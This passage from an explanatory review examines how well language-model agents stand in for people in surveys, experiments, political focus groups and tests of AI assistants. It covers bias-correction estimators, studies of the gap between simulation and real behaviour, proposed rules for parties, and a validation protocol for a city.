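Gains in practice have been modest. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating simulated answers as "potentially informative observations" alongside human ones. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the effective size of the human sample rose to at most 11,275. A correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions would produce a gain of that size. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found a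 bias of 24% to 86% in simulated survey estimates. Correction reduced the bias to below 5% and increased the effective size of the human sample by up to 14%. They also found that researchers with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them to correct the estimate instead of training the model.

The correction therefore makes a synthetic sample valid, but the result depends mostly on the human answers. Researchers also have to repeat the correction for each conclusion. A sample of 200 people might include 20 over 75, and a corrected estimate for that age group would depend on those 20. Researchers can't easily predict which questions will benefit most, either. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a firm has to divide its budget for human answers before it knows how closely people and the model agree on each question.

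### Experiments with people and agents

A mixed-subjects design applies the same correction to an experiment. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe software for this. Suppose that an experiment tests whether a message changes attitudes. The researcher randomly assigns people to see the message or not, and the model predicts each agent's answer both with and without it. One of their estimates of the effect is

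$$\hat\tau = \overline{S^{(1)} - S^{(0)}} + \bigl(\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{S}^{(1)}_1\bigr) - \bigl(\bar{Y}_0 - \bar{S}^{(0)}_0\bigr).$$

The first term is the average simulated effect, where $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(0)}$ are an agent's answers with and without the message. The first bracket is the average human-minus-simulated difference for people who saw the message, and the second is the same difference for people who didn't. If the model exaggerates the effect fivefold, the brackets remove the excess on average. Asking each agent both with and without the message also reduces noise, because whatever makes an agent generally favourable affects both answers and largely cancels.

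van Loon and Kanopka recommend a pilot study to measure how well the model predicts people, followed by a calculation of how to split the budget. Their example uses invented data and prices of $5 for a human answer and 1 cent for a prediction. Those prices show how little a weak model is worth, even in a simple survey. At a correlation of 0.2, adding 5,000 agents to 200 people costs $52, including predictions for the people themselves, and saves the cost of eight more respondents, or $40. With 1,000 agents, the cost falls to $12 and the saving only to about $35. At a correlation of 0.555, 5,000 agents would save about $420.

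### When a party may simulate a focus group

Political parties also want to simulate focus groups, in which a handful of voters discuss a topic with a moderator. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for when a party may do this. Their main distinction is between finding out how voters make sense of politics and testing messages the party has already drafted.

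For the first purpose, they rule out replacing people at any level of risk. A party wants to learn from such a group how views form and shift as people argue, but simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and leave out minority views. In one experiment they cite, simulated groups kept repeating opinions and soon stopped producing new ones. Novelli, interviewed by Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, gives the related reason that models imitate average behaviour well but not outliers, who can change other people's minds.

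For testing messages, the rules depend on what a mistake would cost.

| Stakes | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Prompted personas, or agents based on data about real voters |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Agents based on such data, with human calibration where possible |
| Paid advertising and targeting | Agents calibrated with people's input, plus tests with real voters before anything is released |

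The rules are a reasoned proposal, which Novelli and colleagues illustrate with an invented campaign. Simulated swing voters prefer message A to B and show little interest in C. The party then tests only A and B with real voters, who respond more strongly to B, so it chooses B. The example shows why the human stage matters, but if C would have done best, the party would never find out. A party could guard against this by also testing a few randomly chosen rejected messages with real voters.

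In the table, agents based on more data also count as safer, but richer personas made Prolific's polls worse. A party would have better reason to trust an agent if it had measured the agent's errors on similar messages.

Novelli and colleagues raise two risks that better agents wouldn't remove. A faction could keep running simulations until one supports its view, so they recommend that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it. And a party that stops talking to voters may lose its skill at interpreting them. Novelli and colleagues would also ban some uses, such as simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, or testing messages meant to discourage people from voting.

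### Simulated users in tests of AI assistants

Developers often use a language model to play the customer when they test an AI assistant, because hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive. If the simulated customer doesn't behave like a real one, it distorts the measurement of how good the assistant is.

Simulated users most often distort a test by making it too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* attributes the inflated success rates described earlier to the way simulated customers write. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. An assistant serving such customers rarely has to ask for missing details such as an order number. Simulated users also rated the assistant's service more favourably than people did.

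Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a larger gap where mistakes could be dangerous. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Given the full description, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people who used other sources, such as a search engine. When another language model played the patient, the figure was 60.7%.

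In a sample of 30 real conversations, 16 people left out important information in their first message. People also failed to pick out the models' correct suggestions. The simulated patients showed little of this variety. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, all ten simulated patients chose the right kind of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success at naming conditions also didn't predict which problems real people would find hard. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may help people more, but a test with these simulated patients would have missed the failure.

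The distortion can also go the other way. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping assistant on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. On the hardest three, the assistant always failed with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. If the assistant's true success rate on a task were 20%, it would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

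That problem doesn't affect their comparison between groups of people. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted its performance less accurately for the second group. A developer who tested only with simulated users could miss that the assistant served some customers badly. The success rate also changed with the model that played the user, and the largest difference was between 67.0% and 75.9%.

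Simulated customers can change which of two assistants scores higher, which matters even to a developer who only wants to choose the better one and might not mind if both scores are inflated. Suppose assistant A succeeds 80% of the time when customers give all the details and 30% when they leave something out, while B, which asks more questions, succeeds 75% and 65% of the time. Simulated customers who give every detail make A look better. If half of real customers leave something out, A succeeds 55% of the time and B 70%.

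An assistant trained with simulated users can pick up their habits. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model that was only told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. The copy trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. In an automated test on real requests, adding personas to the role-playing model helped, but the fine-tuned model still gave better results.

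Personas can make a simulated user less realistic. In a small test in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a persona prompt based on the study's own findings made some of the simulated user's habits more humanlike but lowered its overall match with people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports more success from combining simulators that imitate different parts of human behaviour.

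*SimulatorArena* (2025) found more encouraging results. Its simulated users, given profiles of real users' backgrounds and message styles, rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both mathematics tutoring and document writing. That is good enough to discard clearly weak assistants. For the rest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* sensibly recommends having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds.

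### A validation protocol

Suppose a city wants to use agents to estimate how renters and homeowners view 50 planning proposals. It could test the agents as follows.

1. **Fix the claim.** Before running anything, write down which totals or group differences the agents are meant to estimate, and how large an error the decision can tolerate.
2. **Hold out questions.** Choose ten of the 50 proposals at random for the test. Develop the prompts on other questions, and don't change them after seeing the test results.
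3. **Get a human baseline.** Put the ten questions to a random sample of several hundred residents, and repeat them with some of the residents two weeks later to see how often people change their answers.
4. **Run the controls.** Have the model answer with each resident's own profile, with no profile, and with the profiles shuffled so that each resident gets someone else's.
5. **Use a fresh reader.** Train a new classifier to tell renters from homeowners by the agents' answers, and another of the same design on the residents' answers. Test both on people and questions left out of their training.
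6. **Correct the estimates.** For any proposal that matters, ask a random sample of residents about that proposal and apply the correction. Calculate the margin of error with the number of residents, never the number of agents alone.

The two controls in step 4 test different things. If agents without profiles estimate the totals equally well, the personas don't improve those estimates. Shuffling the profiles can't test this, because the same profiles in a different order give the same totals apart from random variation. Shuffling tests whether it matters which resident's profile an agent gets. If agents with shuffled profiles match individual residents' answers, or the gap between renters and homeowners, as well as agents with the correct profiles, the city has no evidence that the profiles carry useful information about those differences.

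If the classifier trained on agents is much more accurate than the one trained on residents, the city shouldn't report the simulated gap between renters and homeowners, even if the totals are accurate.

Finally, the city should disclose the model and its version, the prompts, the source of the profiles, the results of the controls, and how many versions it tried before choosing one. Novelli and colleagues add that a party should label simulated results as such in its internal reports and never present them to outsiders as public opinion. The same rule would suit the city, which should also tell residents how many of them it actually asked.
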